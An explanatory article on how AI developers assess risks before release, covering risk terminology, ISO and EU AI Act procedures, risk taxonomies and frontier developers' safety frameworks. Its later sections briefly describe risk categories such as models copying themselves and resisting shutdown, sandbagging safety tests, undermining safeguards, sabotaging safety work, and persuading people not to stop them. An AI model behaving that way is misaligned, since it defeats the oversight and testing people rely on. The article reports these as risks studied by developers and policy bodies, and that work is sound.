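# How AI Developers Classify and Assess Risks Before Releasing a System

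## What a risk assessment before release consists of

Before a company releases a machine-learning system, it has to carry out a risk assessment, which means working out what harm the system might do and whether the risk is serious enough to change the system, restrict who can use it, or withhold it. For the largest general-purpose models, the assessment covers risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The concern is more likely to be unfair rejections for a program that ranks job applicants, and collisions for one that recognises pedestrians for a car.

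Much of the method and vocabulary comes from older engineering fields, and people in AI use the vocabulary rather loosely. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 frameworks for reducing AI risk and found that even "risk management" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) referred to different actions by different people across frameworks.

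### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. A father asks how much paracetamol to give his feverish daughter, the chatbot answers with the adult dose, and the girl ends up in hospital.

Her injury is the harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product standards, usually called Guide 51, limits harm to people's health, property and the environment. In AI, the word also covers damage to institutions, such as courts or elections. The hazard is whatever could lead to the harm, in this case that the chatbot will state a dose without knowing the patient's age. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone.

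Risk is the possibility of the harm, described by its severity (how bad it would be) and its likelihood (how probable it is, or how often it happens over a stated period). Severity scales often turn on whether the victim can recover. EU guidelines on dangerous products, according to OPSS's *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from the UK's product-safety regulator, sort injuries into four categories partly on that basis. Likelihood takes more unpicking. ISO/IEC break it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has happened. With invented figures, suppose customers ask the chatbot 100,000 questions about doses a month, one answer in 1,000 is wrong enough to injure someone, and one customer in 50 acts on such an answer without reading the box:

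100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 2 injuries a month

Those two injuries a month are the inherent risk, which is the risk before counting any safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. If the pharmacy makes the chatbot copy its doses from the official leaflet, and this removes nine in ten wrong answers, the residual risk is 0.2 injuries a month, or one every five months. This safeguard makes an overdose less likely but no less severe.

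This estimate is less certain than it looks. The developer can measure how often the chatbot gives wrong answers by asking it thousands of questions, but the one in 50 depends on how customers behave, and customers who notice the chatbot quoting leaflets may well stop checking the box. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard better known as ISO 31000, warns in a note that controls (its word for safeguards) may not always have the effect people assume.

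ISO 31000 also causes confusion because it defines risk differently from Guide 51 and the EU's AI Act. It calls risk the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives belong to the organisation doing the assessing and the effect can be good. Guide 51 and *Article 3* of the AI Act define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A measure can therefore address risk in the first sense without reducing it in the second. For example, ISO lists buying insurance as a way to share a risk, which might help the pharmacy's finances a lot but wouldn't protect the girl.

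Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objected to treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. Safety engineers also look for harm from systems that meet their specification. A chatbot that accurately answers every question about drug doses will tell a suicidal customer how many tablets are fatal, and an accuracy test would count that answer as correct.

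### Models and systems, capabilities and propensities

The chatbot is a system built around a model, the trained network, which the pharmacy probably licenses from a large developer. The system also includes an interface, the leaflet lookup, some filters and the people who use it. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found many definitions of a system but few of a model, and those few often relied on the definition of a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes the same distinction. For risk assessment, the users are also part of the system, because the one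 customer in 50 is part of how the harm occurs.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it can affect who is held responsible for a harm and whether a fix works. Sun and colleagues discuss two cases. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat over obscene material and did not blame the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had drawn the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures to the system, though the data may still be in the model.

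A second distinction is between a system's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). The pharmacy's chatbot may be able to ask the child's age but tend not to. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. They scored nearly the same on standard tests as the more reliable versions, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the change.

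Whether a model's capability or its propensity matters more depends on the hazard. Someone who wants help with a poison will push the model to do whatever it can, so capability is the natural thing to test first for deliberate misuse. When a father asks about his feverish child, the harm comes from the model's propensity, meaning how it tends to respond.

Methods for measuring propensities are less developed. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), evaluators have concentrated on capabilities, and the usual indicators of a propensity are simple aggregates of some bias or tendency. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because the standard statistical model of an ability test assumes that the chance of success rises as ability exceeds the difficulty of the question. More of a propensity is not always better. A chatbot can be so willing to answer that it harms people, or so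 reluctant that it is useless. The method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, and estimates the system's tendency from how its responses fare against those intervals. One of the first four tendencies to get such scoring rules was ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge, much like the chatbot that is too willing to answer.

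### The sequence of steps

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 describe much the same loop, the first for any organisation and any kind of risk, the second for products. ISO confirmed the 2018 standard in 2023 and now list it for revision. It is guidance, so a developer cannot obtain a certificate for following it. Put together and applied to an AI release, the steps look like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
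|---|---|---|
| Set the scope and criterion | Intended use, likely users, legal duties | A boundary for the assessment and a level of risk the developer will accept |
| Identify | Past incidents, expert advice, lists of known risks | Hazards, each with a path to a harm |
| Analyse | Test results, usage data, facts about existing safeguards | Estimates of severity and likelihood, with a statement of confidence |
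| Compare | The estimates and the criterion | Risks to accept, to study further or to reduce |
| Treat | Risks above the criterion, possible safeguards and their costs | A changed system and an estimate of residual risk |
| Decide | Residual risk, expected benefits, open doubts | Release, restricted release, delay or cancellation |
| Monitor and repeat | Complaints, incidents, records of use | Corrected estimates, new hazards, another round |

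The criterion comes first because a developer who already has the results and a launch date will find it easy to choose one that the results meet. ISO ask organisations to set criteria at the start but allow them to amend them later. The AI Act is stricter about testing. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes many hiring tools, to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. If the pharmacy has said it will accept at most one hospital admission a year, the leaflet lookup is not enough, because 0.2 admissions a month is 2.4 a year.

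ISO/IEC tell the assessor to identify hazards by asking who will use the product, including vulnerable people, and by considering reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Such misuse need not be malicious. The pharmacy may have built its chatbot for adults asking about their own medicines, but parents will predictably ask about their children's too. AI developers often start from a risk taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting risks, or from a threat model, which traces a path from a system's abilities or behaviour to a specific harm.

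The analysis relies largely on tests. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that let a developer compare systems, while red teams adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team finds no problem, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or time.

For treating risks, ISO/IEC put safe design first, then guards, then information for the user, because even good guards fail and people ignore instructions. Having the chatbot copy doses from the leaflet is a design measure. A filter that blocks any dose above the maximum for the patient's age is a guard, and a line of text telling customers to ask a pharmacist is information. Safeguards can also create risks. If the chatbot refuses every question about doses, some parents will go to a web forum instead.

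Article 9 follows the same order, but requires the provider to judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the residual risk of the whole system are acceptable. The system as a whole has to be judged too because twenty hazards, each just under the criterion, can add up to an unacceptable total.

Risk assessment continues after release because testing beforehand cannot reveal every failure. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

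### Who assesses, and what they write down

The developer sets the criterion, lists the hazards, runs most of the tests and chooses the safeguards. Outsiders take part mainly in the analysis. Developers contract specialist firms and individual experts to red-team a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) before release, by agreement with the companies. External testers may notice things that staff miss, but they have only the access that the developer grants. The company normally decides for itself whether to release the model, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance of a risk beforehand.

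Governments sometimes require more for systems they use themselves. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) describes Canada's rule for federal projects that automate decisions about people. Since 2019, the rule has required an online questionnaire for each project, with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers determine which of four levels the project is assigned to. Projects at the top level, which includes immigration and parole decisions, need external peer review.

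The Canadian questionnaire is an impact assessment, which examines how a planned use of a system would affect people. The organisation deploying the system often writes it, as with the fundamental-rights assessment that the AI Act requires of certain deployers. The other common documents come from the developer. A system card (or model card) accompanies a release and describes how the developer trained the system, which tests it ran, what they found and where the known limits are. A risk report concentrates on the conclusions, covering the threats the developer considered, the safeguards in place and the developer's estimate of the remaining risk. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, so that a reviewer can challenge a particular step. A system card may contain all the same test results without that argument.

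### How the practice developed

Standards for products that may injure their users existed long before chatbots. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, for example, replaced one from 1999. Work specific to language models began with lists of what could go wrong. In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind published a taxonomy of 21 risks from these models, and others later published broader ones.

In 2023, frontier developers began to publish policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model needs further assessment or protection. Anthropic published its policy in September and OpenAI in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. These policies follow only part of the usual risk management cycle. Bengio and colleagues observe that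 they do not fully align with international standards and, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

Governments have also introduced legal duties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security evaluation from services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets transparency requirements for frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps updated, traces the law from the Commission's 2021 proposal to its publication in July 2024 and its amendment in 2026. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, including Article 9, start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI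 inside regulated products.

Lawmakers postponed those dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, but had not yet published EN 18228 as a harmonised standard. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) had already described how EN 18228 turns Article 9 into a structured process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks.

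## How taxonomies sort AI risks

A developer listing what could go wrong with a system can draw on many existing lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of which appeared after 2020. The classifications differ in which risks they include and in their rules for grouping them, and these rules affect what a developer can do with a classification.

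### Four sorting rules

Some taxonomies group risks by cause. In 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI systems into eight paths, based on when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, because of their environment, or independently). Using a language model to write fake news for political gain belongs to the path "after deployment, on purpose". Sorting by cause helps a developer choose safeguards. For example, checking who the users are can help prevent malicious use, but would do little about a model that makes mistakes with honest users. However, the path doesn't show how serious the harm would be, because using a model to write fake news and using one to make a nerve agent can belong to the same path.

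Sorting risks by type of harm suits people who deal with the law. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that regulators organise their rules by domain of harm. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme of this kind from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank. It separates tangible harms from intangible ones, and harms that happened from harms that reasonably could have happened, which are mostly what a developer has to work with before a release.

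Engineers often need to know where in the system a problem arises, because the fix can depend on it. A fault in the training data may require retraining the model, while a filter may be enough for a fault in the output. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers an AI system's purpose, the technologies it contained and its technical failures.

Developers can also sort risks by who gets hurt. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes a card for each risk, on which the assessor records who could be harmed, what kind of harm they could suffer, and what has to happen first. Some text harms people when they read it, while other harms occur only if somebody acts on the text. One card lists psychological harm to the reader, social harm to an outside group and legal harm to the publisher. Sorting this way helps developers decide whom to consult and notice people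 who could be hurt without ever using the system, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

AI failures can be sorted by more than one rule. For its public collection of failures, the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's taxonomy, which sorts them by harm; Goals, Methods, and Failures, which sorts them by technical fault; and the taxonomies of Slattery and colleagues, which sort them by cause and domain.

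### Weidinger and colleagues' six areas

Much of the later work goes back to DeepMind's taxonomy, in which Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted the risks of language models into six areas. Their 2022 version names these as:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
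- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Most of these categories are types of harm, but "malicious uses" is a cause, and human-computer interaction is a situation in which harm can arise. Taxonomies have mixed sorting rules in this way since at least 2021.

By November 2025 the 2021 paper had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar, more than any other document that Slattery and colleagues could look up there. When they tried to sort risks identified by others into the six areas, three groups often did not fit: safety failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses and attacks, and governance failures, including races between developers. These gaps are not very surprising, because DeepMind wrote the taxonomy for language models at a time when they mostly produced text.

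### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, most of whom work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, wanted a single reference that would cover all existing lists of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic papers. They also followed up references and took suggestions from experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

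Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and moves likely papers to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 records and did not look at the other 9,343. When they were otherwise ready to stop, a bug had left one of four papers the team already knew to be essential several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, and the paper came up almost immediately.

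The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts and authors had recommended another 122, and the team kept 31 of those. It left out lists that covered only one sector or one category of risk, and documents not in English.

Five of the authors then copied out each document's categories and subcategories of risk, keeping the original wording as far as possible, and recorded 1,725 entries. Each entry is a heading from one document's list, so there are fewer distinct risks than entries. For example, "privacy risks" and a subheading about leaks of private data count as two entries, and the database includes both the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind taxonomy.

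To classify the entries, the team took the published scheme that fitted best, tried it on a sample, and changed it until the leftovers had somewhere to go. Yampolskiy's eight paths became the Causal Taxonomy after three rounds. The coders gave up on "cause" as a category because it seemed to take in everything else about a risk, including the intent and the timing. They recorded these instead:

| Factor | What the coder records | Share of entries |
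|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action leads to the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | When the risk occurs | After deployment 62%, before 13%, other 25% |

Each entry gets one value per factor, which is "other" if the value is unclear or both values apply. The most common combination is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment (14%).

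The coders recorded how each author presented a risk and did not judge what causes it. The 42% therefore describes how people write about AI, not how much of the harm AI systems cause. Slattery and colleagues come close to confusing the two when they suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. That may be sensible for a particular risk, but the percentages don't show how much effort either approach deserves.

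The Domain Taxonomy grew out of Weidinger and colleagues' six areas. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains (shortened) | Share of entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks | 13% | 67% |
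| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
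| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

About 13% of entries were too vague to place in a domain or did not describe a risk. For the rest, a single reviewer chose the subdomain and took doubtful cases to the team. Many risks fit several subdomains, but the reviewer had to pick the most relevant one.

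The typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest covers 20, and some cover only one. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could suffer, appears in 3% of frameworks. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with each other, appear in 7%. Slattery and colleagues illustrate multi-agent risks with an experiment in which some driving models had learned American conventions for making way for an ambulance and others had learned Indian ones. Although the models shared the goal of clearing the road, they blocked it in 77.5% of scenarios.

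Some apparent gaps may come from how the risks were coded. Only 16% of frameworks have an entry under unequal performance across groups, but 63% have one under unfair discrimination. A framework that combines the two may well have an entry only under discrimination.

### Ethics lists and safety lists

Many of the gaps depend on who wrote the list. In Slattery and colleagues' tables, the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy has entries in every domain except AI system safety, while a well-known 2023 survey of AI alignment has entries only in that domain.

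Something similar is true of research in general. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, two fields that have competed for attention and funding. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and remedy, once from a list for its own field and once from a combined list.

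Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers wrote more about what future capabilities might lead to. Both fields worried about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. A list of risks taken from only one field will therefore probably include transparency but, depending on the field, may omit biased hiring or a model that escapes control.

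Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines ideas from both. They class 95.4% of papers as disengaged, and they describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute. But a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and someone who measures errors in face recognition may have no reason to mention it. The result is better evidence that the two literatures are separate than that researchers are avoiding each other.

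### IBM's risk atlas

IBM built its atlas for companies that use AI, and Bagehorn and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, report that many of its business customers have reasoned about their systems with it. At the top level, IBM sorts risks by where they originate:

- the training data
- inference, when the model is running and people send it inputs
- the output
- non-technical matters, such as governance and legal compliance
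- agentic behaviour, when a system takes actions with some independence

The level below that contains dimensions such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, so privacy appears in several places. IBM treats personal information in the data and personal information in the output as separate risks, whereas Slattery and colleagues have a single subdomain for both. IBM's split is convenient for engineers, who would clean the data in one case and filter the answers in the other, but a privacy lawyer has to collect the relevant risks from several categories.

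*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* similarly argues that the atlas fits the way developers work but makes it harder to match risks to regulations. Eticas has a rival taxonomy to promote, though IBM has included that taxonomy in Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of free tools that connect the atlas to other taxonomies. The tools make it easier to move between taxonomies, but somebody still has to decide which entries correspond.

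### One overdose, three taxonomies

Suppose an assessor wants to classify the case of the pharmacy chatbot that gave a father the adult dose of paracetamol for his daughter.

The case fits most obviously under misinformation harms, one of Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, though imperfectly, because the dose was correct for an adult. It fits equally well under human-computer interaction harms if the main problem is that the father trusted a chatbot with his child's health.

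At least four categories in the Domain Taxonomy could cover this case. False or misleading information is the most natural fit, and Slattery and colleagues illustrate it with a very similar example, misleading information about a medicine. But their definition of toxic content also includes unsafe advice, their definition of overreliance mentions medical emergencies, and an unreliable chatbot could fall under lack of capability or robustness.

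The choice of category also affects who or what is named as the cause in the Causal Taxonomy. In the database, AI is the cause in 87% of the entries on false information but in only 23% of those on overreliance, where authors more often name humans. An assessor who files the overdose under overreliance is therefore more likely to name the father as the cause.

If a pharmacy's chatbot gives a dose without saying that it depends on age, IBM's *AI risk atlas* would probably classify the risk under outputs, as "incomplete advice". If the model had made up the dose, the entry would be "hallucination". If the pharmacy had never decided whether parents were among the intended users, the risk could instead fall outside the technical groups, under governance, as "incomplete usage definition".

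| Taxonomy | Most likely category | Another defensible one | What the change would suggest fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation harms | Human-computer interaction harms | Customers' trust instead of the chatbot's statements |
| Slattery and colleagues | False or misleading information, caused by AI | Overreliance and unsafe use, caused by a human | Warnings and page design instead of the model |
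| IBM | Output: incomplete advice | Non-technical: incomplete usage definition | The pharmacy's plans instead of its software |

All of these placements are reasonable, because the overdose would not have happened without the careless answer, the father's trust in it and the pharmacy's failure to plan for children. If a taxonomy allows only one category per risk, the assessor has to choose one of these placements. The chatbot's accurate answer to the suicidal customer belongs in a different category, called "toxic content" in the Domain Taxonomy and "harmful output" in IBM's list.

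### Whether a taxonomy makes an assessment complete

Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment". They also suggest that organisations can show due diligence by documenting what they have done about each relevant subdomain. A developer could address every subdomain and still produce a poor assessment, but a checklist does help people remember risks, and frontier developers' own lists are much shorter.

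Domains in a taxonomy can overlap, which makes risks harder to sort. For example, a model's ability to write malicious code belongs under dangerous capabilities, while a criminal's use of that ability belongs under cyberattacks. If separate teams handle the two domains, they may do the same work twice, or each may assume that the other has done it.

The list also mixes hazards with harms. Lack of transparency is a hazard, because it hurts nobody directly but can hide an error that does. Unfair discrimination is a harm, so the Domain Taxonomy has an entry for the result when a hiring tool rejects qualified women. If perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the natural entry is lack of capability or robustness, which describes the fault, and there is no subdomain for physical injury as such. The girl's overdose is hard to classify for the same reason. In each case the developer needs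 to know how the hazard leads to the harm, and ticking two entries in different parts of the list doesn't show that.

The number of entries for a risk also does not show how much it matters. False information and multi-agent risks each make up 3% of the MIT AI Risk Repository's database, yet 37% of frameworks mention false information and only 7% mention multi-agent risks. The shares are equal because a few frameworks divide multi-agent risks very finely, including one that covers only those risks. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new frameworks added about 600 entries that April, and another nine added about 200 in December. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, although experts have since ranked its categories.

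Finally, a list compiled from earlier lists will miss any risk that all of them missed. The team left out taxonomies for single sectors and advises people in narrow fields, such as medical diagnostics, to consult those as well. The pharmacy's staff should probably do the same, since none of the 24 subdomains would prompt them to consider children's doses or dangerous combinations of medicines.

### The case for a shared vocabulary

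A risk taxonomy can be useful without ranking risks, just as a library catalogue helps people find books without ranking them. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which for some authors means that a model should not leak its training data and for others means freedom from government surveillance. Two companies that both claim to have dealt with privacy may have done different things, and a common set of subdomains would make the difference visible. In a 2022 joint roadmap, the EU and the United States called shared terminology essential. People have also found the MIT taxonomies useful. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists organisations that have built a framework of controls and a governance toolkit on its work.

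This seems right as a defence against the complaints about overlap, mixed categories and counting. But different people also need to use a vocabulary in the same way. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks reliably, and the overdose, with its four plausible subdomains, suggests that they might not. A fairly simple test would be to give the same fifty cases to several assessors who had no part in the project and see how often they agree.

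Software needs more precise definitions than people do. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the MIT taxonomies come as a spreadsheet, without the formal definitions that would let different companies' programs exchange records. They have built a machine-readable vocabulary for the documents that the AI Act requires. Assessors use it to record each risk and which use of the system gives rise to it.

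The AI Incident Database still describes 23 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, and the subdomain numbering also differs between sources. In the published paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* swaps the two numbers. A developer that reports having assessed "risk 4.2" should therefore include the risk's name.

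## How developers choose which risks to assess

The MIT repository sorts AI risks into 24 subdomains, but frontier developers test their models in depth for only a handful of risks. OpenAI was tracking three areas in 2025, and its main competitors' lists are about as short. One reason is that in-depth testing is expensive. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can take outside specialists and laboratory studies, and no company could do that for hundreds of risks.

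### From a catalogue to a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how companies narrow the list of risks to assess. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what a model could contribute to it. They may also start with something a model does well and ask how people could misuse it. They then use forecasts, expert workshops and tabletop exercises to turn a broad worry into a threat model that specifies a kind of attacker and the tasks that attacker would need help with.

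According to the Forum, a risk belongs on the short list if the model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, even an unlikely one, and the harm could arrive suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

The Forum sees consensus emerging on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers both systems that act against people's intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. The consensus is fairly loose, since the members' frameworks are alike only in that each covers at least two of the three.

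### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually explicit rules for selecting risks, based partly on Meta's. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for every major release, only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Helping a novice make a known biological weapon meets all five criteria.

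A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. For a biological weapon, the model answers a novice's laboratory questions, the novice gets past steps that would otherwise have stopped them, and the resulting weapon kills people. OpenAI was less sure about autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown. It did not track this risk because it judged the threat models too immature. OpenAI did not say which criterion this risk failed, but plausibility seems the closest fit, perhaps along with measurability.

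A risk is measurable if tests can closely gauge the potential for harm. OpenAI can ask a model about each stage of making a biological weapon and have specialists judge the answers. It cannot do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it stopped tracking nuclear risk in 2025.

Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The pharmacy chatbot falls far short of this threshold because, at two injuries a month, it would take more than 80 years to injure 2,000 people.

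A risk is net new only if the outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021. Novices generally could not make biological weapons then, though experts could, so helping novices make them counts. A single convincing scam email would not count, since any competent fraudster could already write one. But OpenAI also treats an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost, so ten million individually tailored scam emails might count.

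Finally, people must feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to remedy it. An epidemic meets this criterion, but the harm from a hiring tool that rejects qualified women probably doesn't, because it builds up over months and the employer can correct the tool and reconsider the applicants.

Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger, and the Forum's list has no equivalent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that a risk does not go away just because nobody can quantify it yet, and that OpenAI should make a qualitative judgement in the meantime. OpenAI's rule avoids thresholds that are hard to enforce because nobody can test for them, but it also gives the least protection against the most poorly understood risks.

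As a compromise, OpenAI created "Research Categories", for which it develops threat models and tests without promising to measure the capabilities at each release. The five categories are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement has the least direct path to harm, but OpenAI is concerned that faster research could produce new dangers more quickly than its staff can find and control them.

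### The developers' lists and their severity floors

OpenAI now has two lists of risks, one in its *Preparedness Framework* and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. At the time, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The other lists below come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

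| Document | Risks on the list | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
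| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | "Severe", with no number |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats, with no number |

Misalignment here means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic is concerned that systems with wide access to sensitive assets could sabotage safety work and so make a later catastrophe more likely.

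The severity floors differ more than the lists do. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion, the floor in OpenAI's legal document is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for financial damage. OpenAI wrote that document partly to comply with California's SB 53, which sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. For comparison, the UK government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, according to the Forum.

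Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must follow a structured process to identify risks. They must always include CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so they cannot exclude one of these by arguing that it would cause too few deaths. OpenAI's legal document uses the same four categories.

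Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Its threshold for severity is vague but apparently very high. For example, its list includes only novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google, by contrast, added lower thresholds in April 2026 for harm that is "significant but not severe". These cover CBRN and misalignment, but not yet cyberattacks or manipulation.

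The threshold also requires that the deaths result from "one incident." If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, more than 50 people would have died, but on a plain reading no single incident would come near the threshold.

### Why persuasion and cyberattacks are on some lists

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, covered persuasion. The company removed that category in April 2025, saying that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, that its rules already forbid using its products for political manipulation, and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria. It did not specify which criterion persuasion fails to meet.

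Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI's framework excludes persuasion because its harms are not "instantaneous or irremediable". He accepted this reasoning for harms that people can correct as they occur, but objected that the harms of persuasion may not be correctable in this way, because a very persuasive system could persuade the people it affects not to stop it. His objection seems right for a system with extreme powers of persuasion, and the framework is supposed to prepare for extreme capabilities. OpenAI has a better case for excluding ordinary propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can answer.

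Google also thinks that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses both points to argue against very costly security for the models concerned, but it still keeps manipulation on its list, labelled as exploratory. So Google and OpenAI may agree about how manipulation works and disagree only about whether a slower harm belongs on the list.

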